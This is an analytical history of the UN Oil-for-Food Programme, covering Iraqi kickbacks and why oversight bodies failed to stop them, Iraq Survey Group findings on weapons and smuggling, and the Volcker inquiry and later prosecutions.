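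The office apparently never answered in writing. According to a British official, the letter went to J. Christer Elfverson because Benon Sevan was away, and Elfverson acknowledged that kickbacks were happening but said the office had no authority to act. Britain also wrote to the missions that had submitted such contracts but has found no replies. Britain did not take the list to the full committee because, the official said, it would have been "yet another agenda item in limbo".

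Fourteen of the fifteen contracts eventually won approval, and suppliers completed eleven. Iraqi records show that the British reviewers had been right about ten of those eleven. The ministries demanded kickbacks on all ten and collected them on at least seven.

UN officials later defended the office by citing at least seventy customs reports from 2001 and 2002 that had alerted the committee to prices that looked high. Only eleven explained the problem in any detail. One put school desks about 50 percent above their price in earlier contracts, and another put computers about 100 percent above the market price.

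The experts passed on suppliers' explanations without comment. One supplier attributed its price to "[b]etter negotiation with the client". Another wrote that prices depended on the negotiating skill of both sides. A third had added 10 percent, the standard kickback rate, for "Company General Overhead". For all three contracts, investigators later obtained side agreements or correspondence in which the supplier agreed to pay Iraq.

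Members put many of the seventy contracts on hold, but only one because of its price. That contract included CD-ROMs, and the customs report found their price reasonable but the charges for delivery and after-sales service much too high. Both the United States and Britain objected. The United States put 33 of the seventy contracts on hold, nearly always because of missing specifications or possible dual use.

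The figure of seventy makes the committee look somewhat worse than it was. The office approved at least 28 of the contracts on its own authority, under the fast track or the Goods Review List, so members had no chance to block them. Darko Mocibob, the programme officer who supplied the list, conceded that including such contracts was probably a mistake.

Blocking all seventy contracts would also have done little to stop the scheme. Iraq demanded about $9.2 million in kickbacks on at least 45 of them, less than 1 percent of what it collected in after-sales-service fees. Objecting to individual contracts could not stop a charge that Iraq imposed on almost everything it bought. The committee needed a general rule, which any member could block.

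### Why nobody stopped the payments

Officials from many countries told the Independent Inquiry Committee that they had heard rumours of kickbacks but had no proof. Most of them did lack proof, partly because nobody had looked for it. The 661 Committee never asked companies to report demands for kickbacks, and it never told all of them that paying was illegal. One American official knew of a company that had complained, but the United States did not tell the 661 Committee because it was unsure whether the company had paid and expected other members to dismiss the case as isolated. Each government could therefore treat its own information as too weak to share, and the committee never saw the pattern.

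Reviewers also focused first on weapons, but the Independent Inquiry Committee pointed out that Iraq could use cash from kickbacks to buy smuggled weapons more dangerous than the dual-use goods that members were blocking. An American official said that overpriced contracts nearly always raised a more serious concern as well, so some holds recorded as dual-use may also have been about price. But this cannot explain why members let many overpriced contracts through.

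When American auditors examined contracts after the invasion, they found overpricing much more often in food, which has world prices, than in other goods. A Norwegian official doubted that anyone could establish a fair price in a market as distorted as Iraq's, but that difficulty was a poor excuse for letting through some of the largest payments. The transport charges in food contracts were, however, harder to check than the price of the grain.

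Each body could also point to another that was supposed to check prices. German officials relied on the UN experts, and one British official believed the experts would prevent anything from going wrong. Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, argued that the United States and Britain were best placed to notice abuses because only they received the complete contracts. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Annan told investigators that detecting fraud was part of the customs experts' job, a wider duty than Johnston recognised. There is no sign that the 661 Committee ever asked the experts for a fuller analysis.

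It is harder to establish how far governments were protecting their own companies. Russia, whose firms were major suppliers, said it would not risk a company's reputation over rumours. American officials said Russia usually dismissed the allegations and prevented further investigation. China reportedly regarded kickbacks as a legal matter between Iraq and its suppliers, though it did not confirm this to investigators. These positions suited the two countries' exporters, but the records do not prove that this was the motive. Officials from Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, which were not friends of Iraq, also said they had received no complaints from companies.

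The United States and Britain probably held back mainly because they wanted to preserve the sanctions. Both were already being criticized for the contracts they had on hold, and Britain considered it "politically impossible" to keep a contract on hold over price alone without the UN office's support. John Ruggie, a former adviser to Annan, inferred that the two governments had "held their noses" to keep the sanctions in place. Ruggie had reason to shift blame away from the UN, but an American official similarly described maintaining the sanctions as the first priority and improving them as the second. After April 2001 the committee held about thirty formal meetings without discussing kickbacks, and it returned to the subject only after Saddam Hussein's government had fallen.

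### The repricing of 2003

When the occupation government took over Iraq's ministries in 2003, Iraqi officials told it that nearly every contract since Phase VIII, which began in mid-2000, included the extra fee. In July the occupation government asked the UN to remove the fee from contracts that suppliers had not yet fulfilled. Some suppliers disputed the 10 percent cut, which slowed the work, but the UN had renegotiated all but 251 contracts by the time the Programme closed on 21 November. The renegotiated contracts included at least nine of the seventy with suspicious prices, and the price of each of the nine fell by about 10 percent. When the 661 Committee discussed the repricing that October, no member denied that the kickbacks existed.

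Suppliers' willingness to accept the cut is good evidence that many prices had included a kickback, although some may have agreed just to save a sale. A separate review by two US Defense Department agencies suggested that the total overpricing was larger. In September 2003, they reported potential overpricing in at least 48 percent of the 759 approved contracts they reviewed.

| | Share of contracts overpriced | Average overpricing in those contracts |
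|---|---|---|
| Food | 87% | 22% of the contract's value |
| Other goods | 37% | 20% of the contract's value |

The overpriced contracts were worth $3.1 billion, of which the auditors considered $656 million excessive. That is about 21 percent, twice the standard kickback. Transport fees probably account for part of the difference, since AWB's payments on the "Bei Hai" alone came to more than a fifth of what it received. Suppliers may also have taken extra profit or charged more for the risk of doing business with Iraq, and the auditors could have misjudged some prices.

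In September 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee calculated that Iraq had received $1.06 billion in after-sales-service fees and $530 million in transport fees. It lowered the after-sales figure to $1.02 billion in October. The total of $1.55 billion to $1.59 billion is about 4.5 percent of the $34.5 billion in goods. That is well below the standard 10 percent, mainly because Iraq did not impose the general fee until more than three years into the Programme. The total includes only the money that reached Iraq. If suppliers kept some of the excess that the American auditors found, the escrow account lost more than Iraq gained.

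## Did the controls keep Iraq from rebuilding banned weapons?

Iraq did not rebuild its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons between 1991 and 2003, but it did build missiles that exceeded the range the UN allowed. Bombing, UN inspections and Iraq's own secret demolitions had removed most of its old arsenal by 1996. After that, the main restraint was probably Saddam Hussein's wish to have the sanctions lifted, because the discovery of a weapons programme would have ruined his chances. Controls on imports and oil money made rebuilding slower and more expensive, but Iraq still smuggled in hundreds of missile engines. There is little evidence on whether the 661 Committee's review of contracts made a difference.

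### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

Most of the evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, a team of Americans, Britons and Australians that the US government set up after the invasion to search for banned weapons. It had more than 1,200 members, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. David Kay directed the search until the end of 2003. His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectorate UNSCOM, presented the findings in September 2004 in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI*. Duelfer was an adviser to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), but he described the conclusions as his own, not those of the intelligence agencies.

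The Survey Group used captured documents, interviews and site visits. By September 2004, more than 900 staff in Qatar had scanned about 36 million pages, and linguists had examined roughly a third of them. Another 20,000 boxes, holding about the same amount of material, had only recently arrived. Interrogators questioned detained former ministers and scientists, gave some of them written "homework", and checked their answers against the documents. One interrogator talked with Saddam over several months.

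Duelfer wrote that, in most ways, the Survey Group could gather less information than the UN inspectors before it. Troops had left sites unguarded, and looters had stripped many sites, sometimes down to the concrete. The first American unit to hunt for weapons had looked for stockpiles rather than evidence of what had happened to them. From November 2003 the insurgency made travel dangerous, and two soldiers died protecting an inspection. The Survey Group ended its site visits in November 2004, according to its *Note for the Comprehensive Report With Addendums*.

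The interviews had problems too. Detainees feared prosecution, tended to blame people who were dead, and could discuss the questions with each other in their camp. The team had only 15 to 20 experts on Iraq's weapons at a time, and most analysts stayed a couple of months. Only the chaplain served from the beginning until the drafting of the report. An addendum in 2005 criticised "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators and the detention of the wrong people, according to Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005).

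These limits matter more for the findings on small laboratories and Saddam's intentions than for the finding that Iraq had no large stockpiles or weapons factories, which would have been hard to hide from more than a year of searching. Duelfer warned that Saddam often gave his officials no explicit orders, so the lack of documents about weapons plans didn't show whether he had any. That may be right, but it also makes the finding about his intentions very hard to disprove.

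### What it found

The table summarizes the key findings of *Regime Strategic Intent* and the Survey Group's other chapters, with the Survey Group's wording about its confidence in quotation marks.

| Field | Weapons and programmes | Capacity in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended the programme in 1991; "no evidence to suggest concerted efforts to restart the program" | The ability to rebuild had "progressively decayed" |
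| Chemical | The Survey Group "judges" that Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; "no credible indications" that it resumed production | Iraq "probably had a capability" to make large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months |
| Biological | Iraq "appears to have destroyed" its undeclared weapons and "probably destroyed" the remaining bulk agent; "no direct evidence" of plans for a new programme after 1996 | Iraq "could have re-established" an elementary programme within weeks or months |
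| Missiles | "No evidence" that Iraq kept Scud-type missiles; Saddam "clearly intended to reconstitute long-range delivery systems" | Missiles in service that exceeded the permitted range, and designs for much longer ones |

The Survey Group worded its findings most cautiously on biological weapons because Iraq had destroyed them secretly and then lied about it. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 biological bombs it had declared, which left up to 25 unaccounted for. It also recovered some bacterial seed stocks that an Iraqi official had kept until 2003. Searchers found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

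Missiles were different because the UN let Iraq have them up to a range of 150 kilometres. Iraq could therefore keep its engineers and factories busy on legal work. By 2002 it had given its army the Al Samoud II, which UN inspectors found exceeded the limit by about 30 kilometres. Iraq was still destroying these missiles when the inspectors left in March 2003. The Survey Group also found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a 1,000-kilometre cruise missile. None had reached production.

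Iraq's dual-use capacity grew after 1996, as money from the Programme and from illegal trade revived its industry. Iraq built new chemical plants, employed researchers from its former chemical weapons programme, and gave scientists large pay rises to keep them. But the chemical industry had not regained its pre-1991 capacity when the invasion began, and the Survey Group could not determine whether Iraq meant to use it for weapons.

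The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to recreate his banned weapons once sanctions ended and the economy had stabilised, mainly to counter Iran. It found no written plan and no group of planners. Its evidence came largely from Saddam's lieutenants, who understood this to be his aim from their long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks. Several senior Iraqis said they had "assumed" he would restart the nuclear programme.

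The findings on Saddam's nuclear ambitions are hard to reconcile. One passage describes him as willing to pursue a nuclear capability "irrespective of international pressure", while another describes this ambition as secondary to ending the sanctions. The second description is more convincing, because he made no concerted effort to restart the programme in twelve years.

### How Iraq bought prohibited goods

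The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms factories, did much of the illegal buying. One of its senior officials told the Survey Group that its budget had grown from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. According to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the commission also had about $365 million in hard currency, including $300 million from illicit oil trade with Syria, Jordan and Turkey. Iraq conducted much of this trade under protocols, agreements with neighbouring states to exchange oil and goods outside the Programme.

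The commission bought abroad in two ways. For ordinary materials and machines, its import committees met every night at the Baghdad trade fair site and made suppliers bid against each other. For weapons and other sensitive goods, its "Special Office" sent requests to the Iraqi Intelligence Service, whose officers in Iraqi embassies received instructions by diplomatic pouch and looked for sellers.

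The most important front company was Al-Basha'ir, which the commission had set up in 1991. It traded in food and building materials to disguise its real business. For an illegal purchase, its managers prepared one set of papers listing the real goods, such as spare parts for tanks, and another listing harmless ones, such as air conditioning systems. Many shipments went through Syria, where companies with ties to the country's leaders helped move them.

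The commission paid suppliers much as the UN did. It opened letters of credit at banks in Jordan and Lebanon, and released the money after the goods arrived and passed inspection.

Iraq also used false end-user certificates, which misstate who will receive an export. In early 2003 the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport agreed to sell Iraq weapons but demanded such certificates, according to Iraqi documents. An Iraqi delegation then went to Damascus to get them from the Syrian defence ministry. The Survey Group did not know how much of the equipment reached Iraq before the invasion. The Russian government denied supplying Iraq with weapons.

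Three purchases show how these methods worked.

Between 2001 and 2003, Iraq bought about 280 missile engines from Poland outside the Programme. They came from decommissioned Volga anti-aircraft missiles and were the type used in the Al Samoud II. A Polish front company called Ewex acquired them through scrap dealers from yards run by Poland's military property agency. One of Ewex's founders was a doctoral student with links to Iraqi intelligence. Iraq paid about $1.3 million for one batch of 96 engines and brought shipments in through Syria. Many engines arrived damaged, and the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had fitted any of the Polish engines to missiles in service.

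Iraq also bought from the Indian company NEC outside the Programme. NEC designed and built a plant to make ammonium perchlorate, which makes up more than half the weight of a modern solid rocket propellant. In May 2000 NEC agreed to supply 40 kilograms of carbon fibre, a strong, light material useful in missiles and nuclear equipment. The Indian government began an investigation in 2001, but NEC kept selling to Iraq and considered putting another company's name on the contracts.

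The third purchase was more ambiguous. In 2001 Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission wanted computer-controlled machine tools, but foreign suppliers were reluctant to sell to it, so it asked the Military Industrialization Commission to buy them. The Survey Group thought Al-Basha'ir had probably handled the deal through a secret channel. But one source said Iraq had avoided machines with five or six axes, which can cut more complicated shapes, because they would have "broken sanctions". Iraqi records also showed that the Atomic Energy Commission had filled in UN declaration forms for eight three-axis machines. If the source was right, the control lists influenced what Iraq ordered even when it was buying secretly.

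The Programme still contributed indirectly to military procurement. Civilian ministries posed as the end users of trucks and other goods meant for the army. A senior Iraqi source also told the Survey Group that Iraq had left kickbacks from Belarusian suppliers in a bank in Belarus to pay for future illegal imports.

### The purchases nobody checked

The Survey Group listed suspicious dual-use purchases, attempted purchases and price enquiries from the sanctions years. In *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, it said it lacked full technical specifications and did not know which exports the UN had approved, so it could not "determine whether UN sanctions were actually breached". It also said that investigating such breaches was outside its scope.

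In one entry, an Indian company offered ten tonnes of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin to an Iraqi state drug company in January 2003, just after the Security Council had added the drug to the Goods Review List. The Survey Group could not confirm that the deal went through. In another, a Turkish company began supplying autoinjectors of atropine, a nerve-agent antidote, in August 2002, four months before the Council set limits on them. The Survey Group corrected a third entry in March 2005 because the transfer had taken place before the sanctions began.

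To settle these cases, somebody would have had to compare the captured contracts with the 661 Committee's files. Without that comparison, the list cannot show how often the committee approved goods that helped a weapons-related project, or how many dangerous purchases its holds prevented.

The evidence is somewhat better for 1996 to 1998, when inspectors could still check declared dual-use imports in Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned programme. Inspectors did notice undeclared dual-use goods, which Iraqi officials said they had bought from private traders on the "local market". The main danger in those years therefore probably came from outside the licensed trade, but this is weak evidence about the period after the inspectors left.

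In September 2004 Duelfer had no firm view on whether Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war. He still thought Iraq might have had mobile biological laboratories, although a long investigation had found little to confirm this.

### Why Iraq did not rebuild

Bombing in 1991 crippled Iraq's chemical weapons programme and hit many missile plants, but it left large stocks behind. UN inspectors later disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent, according to "Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked" (Lopez and Cortright, *Foreign Affairs*, 2004). Iraq learned to move important equipment out of buildings that the Americans were likely to bomb. After American and British air strikes in December 1998 destroyed a plant that made nitric acid, a propellant ingredient, Iraq arranged to buy the acid from Egypt through Syria.

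Inspections removed much of what the bombing had missed. The inspectors accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles and demolished Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. Saddam at first tried to hide weapons, but the inspections of June and July 1991 were more intrusive than he had expected, so Iraq itself destroyed its remaining stocks that summer.

The inspectors were slower to uncover the biological programme. Iraq expanded its Al Hakam plant from 1992 to 1994, using fermentation tanks it had made itself, while the embargo and the inspections were in force. The inspectors traced a foreign supplier from the packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier told them how much bacterial growth medium it had sold, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, and the inspectors used the figures to press Iraq into admitting part of the programme in 1995. The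 Survey Group judged that Iraq then abandoned the programme because it could become an embarrassment.

The four years after inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 offer a rough test of how much depended on their presence. Iraq sped up its missile work and bought more missile parts, but the Survey Group found no sign that it had restarted its other weapons programmes before the inspectors returned. Inspections may have restrained the missile programme, but something else must have held back the others. Iraq may also have expected the inspectors to come back.

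Export controls had hindered Iraq even before the embargo. UNMOVIC reported that Iraq had bought about 95 percent of the ingredients for its chemical agents abroad, and that it ran short after governments began restricting their export in 1984. Iraq responded by using brokers and false certificates, buying in countries with weaker controls, and stockpiling. When it could not import fermentation equipment for a biological weapons plant, it took equipment from civilian facilities. The controls caused delays and raised costs, but Iraq still built a large arsenal.

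Lopez and Cortright credited the later sanctions with stopping several important shipments, including specialised aluminium tubes and the missile gyroscopes that Jordan intercepted in 1995. However, the import controls failed to keep out another shipment of gyroscopes, which UN inspectors recovered from the bottom of the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it. Lopez and Cortright took some of their other examples of interceptions from a British government dossier of September 2002, which was badly wrong about the weapons Iraq still had.

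The chemical evidence is harder to explain by import controls alone. Iraq would have needed to import phosphorus compounds to produce nerve agents in quantity. The Survey Group had no credible indication that Iraq had acquired, or even tried to acquire, large amounts of them through its smuggling networks. Iraq might have expected such an attempt to fail, but the same networks were delivering missile engines, so it more likely decided not to try.

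Lopez and Cortright also emphasised the control of Iraq's oil money. Military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. The shortage of money helps explain the decline of Iraq's army, and would also have seriously hindered a nuclear programme. It explains the absence of biological weapons less well, because they are much cheaper. Iraq had expanded Al Hakam when it was desperately poor, and did not revive the biological programme when its illegal income rose after 1996.

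Saddam's wish to end the sanctions better explains why he destroyed weapons in 1991, gave up the biological programme in 1995, and put most of his later effort into missiles, where permitted work provided cover for banned work. The Survey Group relied heavily on detainees for its account of his motives, but Iraq's behaviour supports that account. The Survey Group's chemical weapons analysts also thought he might have feared an attack if anyone discovered banned weapons.

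The sanctions are still important in this explanation. Saddam could gain from disarming only because the Council had sanctions to lift, and he had reason to fear discovery only because inspectors and foreign intelligence services were looking. Ekeus, the former head of UNSCOM, described the sanctions as the stick and their removal as the carrot. The promise of removal became less credible as the United States refused to ease the sanctions in return for partial compliance. In 1998 Iraq concluded that it would never satisfy the inspectors and stopped cooperating fully. It then tried to weaken the sanctions, but reviving its weapons programme would have put that strategy at risk too.

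### Were the sanctions about to collapse?

Lopez and Cortright argued that the United States had abandoned a system that was working. In their view, the Goods Review List had restored agreement on the Security Council by ending the dispute over civilian goods, and the arms embargo "could have been sustained indefinitely". They proposed strengthening it by installing detection equipment at Iraq's borders and closing the oil pipeline to Syria.

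The Survey Group judged that the sanctions were failing and that by the end of 1999 Iraq was "within striking distance" of a de facto end to them. Duelfer wrote that by 2001 prohibited goods were entering Iraq "with virtually no problem", and that the aluminium tubes were the only notable items anyone had stopped.

The Survey Group had much better evidence on smuggling than Lopez and Cortright, who published their article in the summer of 2004, before the Group's report appeared. Their claim that the controls were "highly effective" in keeping out the means to rebuild does not hold for missiles. The 2002 reform did not stop the smuggling either, because the Council had dropped the proposed border controls. Iraq received three shipments of Polish engines and parts that year, and was still negotiating arms purchases in Moscow weeks before the invasion.

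Duelfer's case for an approaching collapse is strongest for the period before the September 2001 attacks on the United States, which he acknowledged reversed much of Iraq's progress. By the end of 2002 the Council had passed a tougher resolution and the inspectors were back. Iraq was under far more pressure than two years earlier, but much of that pressure came from the American forces gathering around it, which Duelfer thought could not stay for long. Lopez and Cortright also counted on the threat of attack to persuade Syria and other neighbours to cooperate, but they did not explain how the United States could have maintained that threat for years without carrying it out.

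James Dobbins, a former American diplomat, argued in *'Oil for Food' Worked* (2004) that the Programme had fed Iraqis and prevented Saddam from rebuilding his military threat. The Programme did keep most of the oil money out of his hands, and by easing hardship it made the embargo easier for other governments to support. But it also paid for the recovery of industries that Iraq could have used to make weapons. If the sanctions had collapsed in 2003, Iraq would have been better equipped to resume making chemical weapons than it was when the Programme began.

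## What did the Volcker inquiry establish, and who was held to account?

The Volcker inquiry concluded that Iraq had taken illegal payments on the contracts of most companies it traded with under the Programme. It also concluded that Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the Programme, had secretly profited from Iraqi oil, and that the UN's leaders had known about kickbacks without reporting them to the Security Council. Few people went to prison. American authorities collected large settlements from companies, while Russia and China, whose firms Iraq had favoured, have announced no prosecutions. The UN adopted weaker versions of several proposed reforms and rejected others.

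### How the inquiry gathered evidence

In January 2004 the Baghdad newspaper *Al-Mada* published a list of about 270 people and organisations that had supposedly received rights to buy Iraqi oil. The list included Sevan. Annan announced an independent inquiry in March, and on 21 April the Security Council unanimously welcomed the inquiry in Resolution 1538 and called on all governments to cooperate.

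Volcker served with Richard Goldstone and Mark Pieth. Goldstone, a South African judge, had been chief prosecutor of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Pieth, a Swiss professor of criminal law, chaired the working group on foreign bribery at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They had a staff of more than seventy-five people from twenty-eight countries.

The inquiry could not compel evidence or charge anyone with a crime. Annan ordered UN staff to cooperate or face discipline, but companies, governments and former officials could refuse. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005) explained that its findings rested on a "reasonable sufficiency" of evidence, which might not be enough for a criminal court.

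Most of the twelve million pages it collected came from the UN's own files. Governments and private parties supplied about half a million, and some thirty financial institutions in seven countries provided records. The Independent Inquiry Committee also described how much help it had received from governments:

| Government | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Iraq (after the invasion) | Opened ministry records and made many witnesses available |
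| France and Britain | Helped substantially and promptly |
| Russia and China | Allowed interviews with many officials, but supplied no documents and did not make staff of state-owned companies available |
| United States | The State Department helped, except on smuggling; the Justice and Homeland Security departments did not cooperate |
| Jordan, Turkey and Syria | Gave very little information about their trade with Iraq outside the Programme |

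Iraqi records could show a payment on a Russian or Chinese contract, but investigators often could not find out who in the company had known about it.

Before making an adverse finding, the inquiry notified the person or company and invited a reply. Those who had refused an interview could not see the evidence against them. A staff member who had not written the passage checked each factual statement against its source. The inquiry withheld the names of most Iraqi witnesses for their safety and those of most diplomats because their governments insisted. As a result, readers often cannot judge how reliable a witness was.

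### How many companies were involved?

Investigators had nearly complete ledgers for the oil surcharges, but their evidence on the fee Iraq charged suppliers of goods was patchier because some ministries' records were missing. They relied on secret side agreements, ministry ledgers, company letters, and bank statements from Jordan and Lebanon. If they had no payment data for a contract from Phase VIII or later, they assumed the supplier had paid, because Iraq had enforced the fee even against its own front companies.

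| Basis for the after-sales-service fees | Contracts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data for the contract | 3,554 | $495 million |
| Projection from Iraq's general policy | 3,204 | $529 million |
| Total | 6,758 | $1,024 million |

The projection includes a 10 percent reduction, because Iraq had failed to collect about that share of what it demanded on the known contracts. Payment data also covered only $225 million of the $527 million in transport fees. More than half of the kickback total is therefore an estimate. It is probably a good one, since Iraq applied the policy so widely, but it is weak evidence against any particular company.

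In October 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee linked illegal payments to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 goods suppliers (62 percent) and 139 of the 248 oil buyers (56 percent). It warned that naming a company did not prove that the company had made, authorised or known about a payment, because an agent or a later buyer of the oil might have paid.

The figure for suppliers was slightly too high because it included 27 companies that investigators had decided did not belong on the list. Removing them would lower the share by less than one percentage point. The figure also included 148 companies that investigators had not had time to notify. The inquiry left all 175 out of its published table of payments, which named 2,078 suppliers.

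Many press reports nevertheless said that "nearly half" of the companies in the Programme had made illicit payments. That figure probably came from dividing about 2,200 companies by 4,500, the approximate number of contractors that the inquiry had announced in August. The final tables had a smaller total, counting only suppliers whose goods Iraq had received and the UN had paid for, and leaving out contracts that UN agencies had placed for the Kurdish north.

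Most of the companies did not answer the inquiry's letters.

| Reply | Goods suppliers | Oil buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted knowingly making illegal payments | 26 | 1 |
| Accepted that payments were or may have been made, but denied knowing at the time | 10 | 0 |
| Accepted that payments were or may have been made, but had thought them legitimate | 41 | 2 |
| Denied making illegal payments | 152 | 18 |
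| Took no position or asked for confidentiality | 64 | 5 |
| Did not reply | 1,785 | 101 |
| Received no notice | 175 | 12 |

Silence was not an admission. Some companies had closed or moved, and others had good legal reasons to say nothing while prosecutors were investigating.

### Sevan and Yakovlev

Sevan asked Iraq for oil while running the Programme, and directed the allocations to a small trading company, African Middle East Petroleum. Between 1998 and 2001 the company bought and resold about 7.3 million barrels, netting about $1.5 million. It sent $579,669 to a Geneva account controlled by Fred Nadler, a close friend of Sevan. Over roughly the same period, Sevan and his wife deposited $147,184 in cash at banks in New York.

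The case that Sevan had received the oil money rested on the timing of withdrawals from Nadler's account and deposits by Sevan. On 29 March 2000, for example, someone withdrew $18,000 in cash from Nadler's account while Sevan was in Geneva. Sevan flew back to New York on 1 April and deposited $9,000 on 7 April and $8,000 on 11 April. Similar withdrawals and deposits occurred repeatedly over three years. Sevan had told the UN that an aunt in Cyprus had given him $160,000 in cash, but the Independent Inquiry Committee doubted that she could have afforded it. No document recorded Nadler handing him money, but the pattern is hard to explain if he did not.

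Sevan denied wrongdoing. After one two-and-a-half-hour interview, he offered to answer further questions, but only in writing. The inquiry refused, and would not show him its new evidence without another interview. American prosecutors charged Sevan and Nadler in January 2007, but Sevan had returned to Cyprus and the case never came to trial.

It is harder to establish what Iraq gained from Sevan. He argued for more oil-industry parts and for the release of contracts on hold, but so did many other UN officials and Council members. He also withheld evidence of kickbacks from the 661 Committee, which clearly helped Iraq, though he may have had other reasons, such as protecting the Programme.

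Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, leaked confidential bidding information in 1996 to a French friend, Yves Pintore. Pintore used it to seek a bribe from SGS, a Swiss company competing to inspect Iraq's oil exports. The inquiry had no evidence that SGS paid, and the contract went to Saybolt. But investigators found that other UN contractors had paid more than $950,000 into Yakovlev's offshore account. He pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering in New York on the day the inquiry published its findings.

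### Who was supposed to supervise Sevan?

The UN's leaders gave conflicting accounts of who supervised Sevan. Annan said that Sevan "worked" for the 661 Committee, although Annan had appointed him and could remove him. Annan had made Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, responsible for overseeing the Programme. She spoke to Sevan almost every day, but said that she had never overseen the Programme in practice and that questions about his decisions should have gone to Annan. Iqbal Riza, Annan's chief of staff, claimed to have had almost no substantive role, but his handwritten notes showed that he had read Sevan's papers closely and often discussed them with Annan.

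Annan, Fréchette and Sevan all knew about the kickbacks by March 2001. Annan said he had raised them informally with Council members, but none of his regular reports to the Council mentioned them. He and Fréchette apparently did not know how much evidence Sevan's office had collected. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Annan's management "fell short of the standards" the UN should maintain and that Fréchette's oversight of Sevan was inadequate. It also faulted Annan for not ordering a thorough investigation in 1999, when the press reported his son's connection with the inspection company Cotecna.

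An earlier interim report criticised Riza for approving the shredding of three years of office files the day after the Council adopted Resolution 1538. Riza said the papers were duplicates.

The inquiry made "no formal findings" about the Security Council, but it concluded that the Council had failed to define who was responsible for what, so that neither the 661 Committee nor the Secretariat was in overall charge. This confusion allowed each to leave the handling of fraud to the other, though it does not excuse officials who knew about kickbacks and failed to report them.

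### The only official the UN dismissed

In August 1996, Joseph Stephanides told a British diplomat how far Lloyd's Register would have to lower its bid to win the contract to inspect goods. UN rules required him to keep such information confidential and treat all bidders impartially. Annan dismissed him for this around the end of May 2005, four months before he was due to retire.

Stephanides accepted that he might have committed a "technical violation", but said Chinmaya Gharekhan, the chairman of the UN steering committee, had authorised the approach. Gharekhan remembered no such instruction. Edward Gnehm, a former American deputy ambassador to the UN, supported Stephanides and said the United States had told Stephanides to negotiate the price down. The inquiry replied that Gnehm had not been Stephanides's superior, and kept its finding.

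An internal UN disciplinary panel disagreed with the dismissal. It sympathised with his argument that the UN had made him a "sacrificial lamb", according to Fox News' *U.N. Body Seeks Reinstatement of Employee Fired Over Oil-for-Food*. CBS News' *Oil-For-Food Official Reinstated* reported that the panel also recommended an apology and about $200,000. In November Annan reinstated him with full pay but refused the apology and the damages, according to UN News' *Annan reinstates UN staff member fired over Oil-for-Food misconduct* (2005).

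Annan still maintained that Stephanides had broken the rules. His spokesman argued in the United Nations statement *Secretary-General Provides Clarifications on Case of Joseph Stephanides* (2005) that the panel had focused too much on whether the bids were still confidential. The dispute then went to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard it in plenary session. According to the Slovak legal article *Posuny v ramci medzinarodneho spravneho prava*, the tribunal issued only two plenary decisions in almost fifty years.

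The leak was a breach, and Stephanides admitted the contact. But several governments had wanted to steer the contract for political reasons, and dismissing him alone was out of proportion to his part in it.

### What national authorities did

American prosecutors could not easily use the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against foreign bribery, because it prohibits payments to foreign officials and most of the kickbacks and surcharges went to the Iraqi government itself. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, therefore relied largely on charges of fraud or false accounting. A company that recorded a kickback as an ordinary service fee, for example, had falsified its books.

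| Company | Year | Paid to American authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron | 2007 | $30 million |
| Vitol | 2007 | $17.5 million |
| Volvo | 2008 | $19.6 million |
| General Electric | 2010 | $23.4 million |

About a dozen other companies settled. Vitol pleaded guilty in a New York state court to grand larceny. The oil trader David Chalmers received two years in prison, and Oscar Wyatt, founder of the American company Coastal, received a year and a day.

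A New York jury also convicted Tongsun Park, a South Korean businessman, of conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Iraq, and a judge sentenced him to five years. Iraq had paid Park and another intermediary as part of a plan to bribe Boutros-Ghali during the negotiations over the Programme. The inquiry examined Boutros-Ghali's bank accounts and found no sign that he had received any of the money.

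Australia set up a royal commission under Terence Cole, a former judge, to investigate AWB, the wheat exporter, which had paid about A$290 million in disguised fees. Cole could compel witnesses and documents, and went further than the Volcker inquiry. In November 2006 he concluded that AWB had knowingly disguised payments to Iraq and deceived the UN, and recommended that the authorities consider charges against twelve people. The police dropped their criminal investigation in 2009. In civil cases, courts fined AWB's former managing director A$100,000 in 2012 and its former chairman A$50,000 in 2017, and temporarily banned both from running companies. Another former executive won his case.

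Britain obtained a few convictions. The engineering company Weir pleaded guilty in 2010, and a Scottish court fined it £3 million and confiscated £13.9 million. In 2011 a London court jailed two former directors of the bridge builder Mabey & Johnson, one for twenty-one months and the other for eight.

French courts reached conflicting verdicts. In 2013 a Paris court acquitted the oil company Total and its co-defendants, including the former interior minister Charles Pasqua. In 2016 an appeal court convicted Total and fined it €750,000. It also convicted Vitol, which had argued that its American guilty plea protected it from a second prosecution, and fined it €300,000. France's highest court upheld both convictions in 2018. In 2015 another Paris court acquitted fourteen companies accused of paying kickbacks on goods.

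India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, left the government after the inquiry named him as a beneficiary of Iraqi oil, which he denied. Iraq sued dozens of companies in New York in 2008 for cheating the Programme, but American courts dismissed the suit because Iraq's own government had run the scheme.

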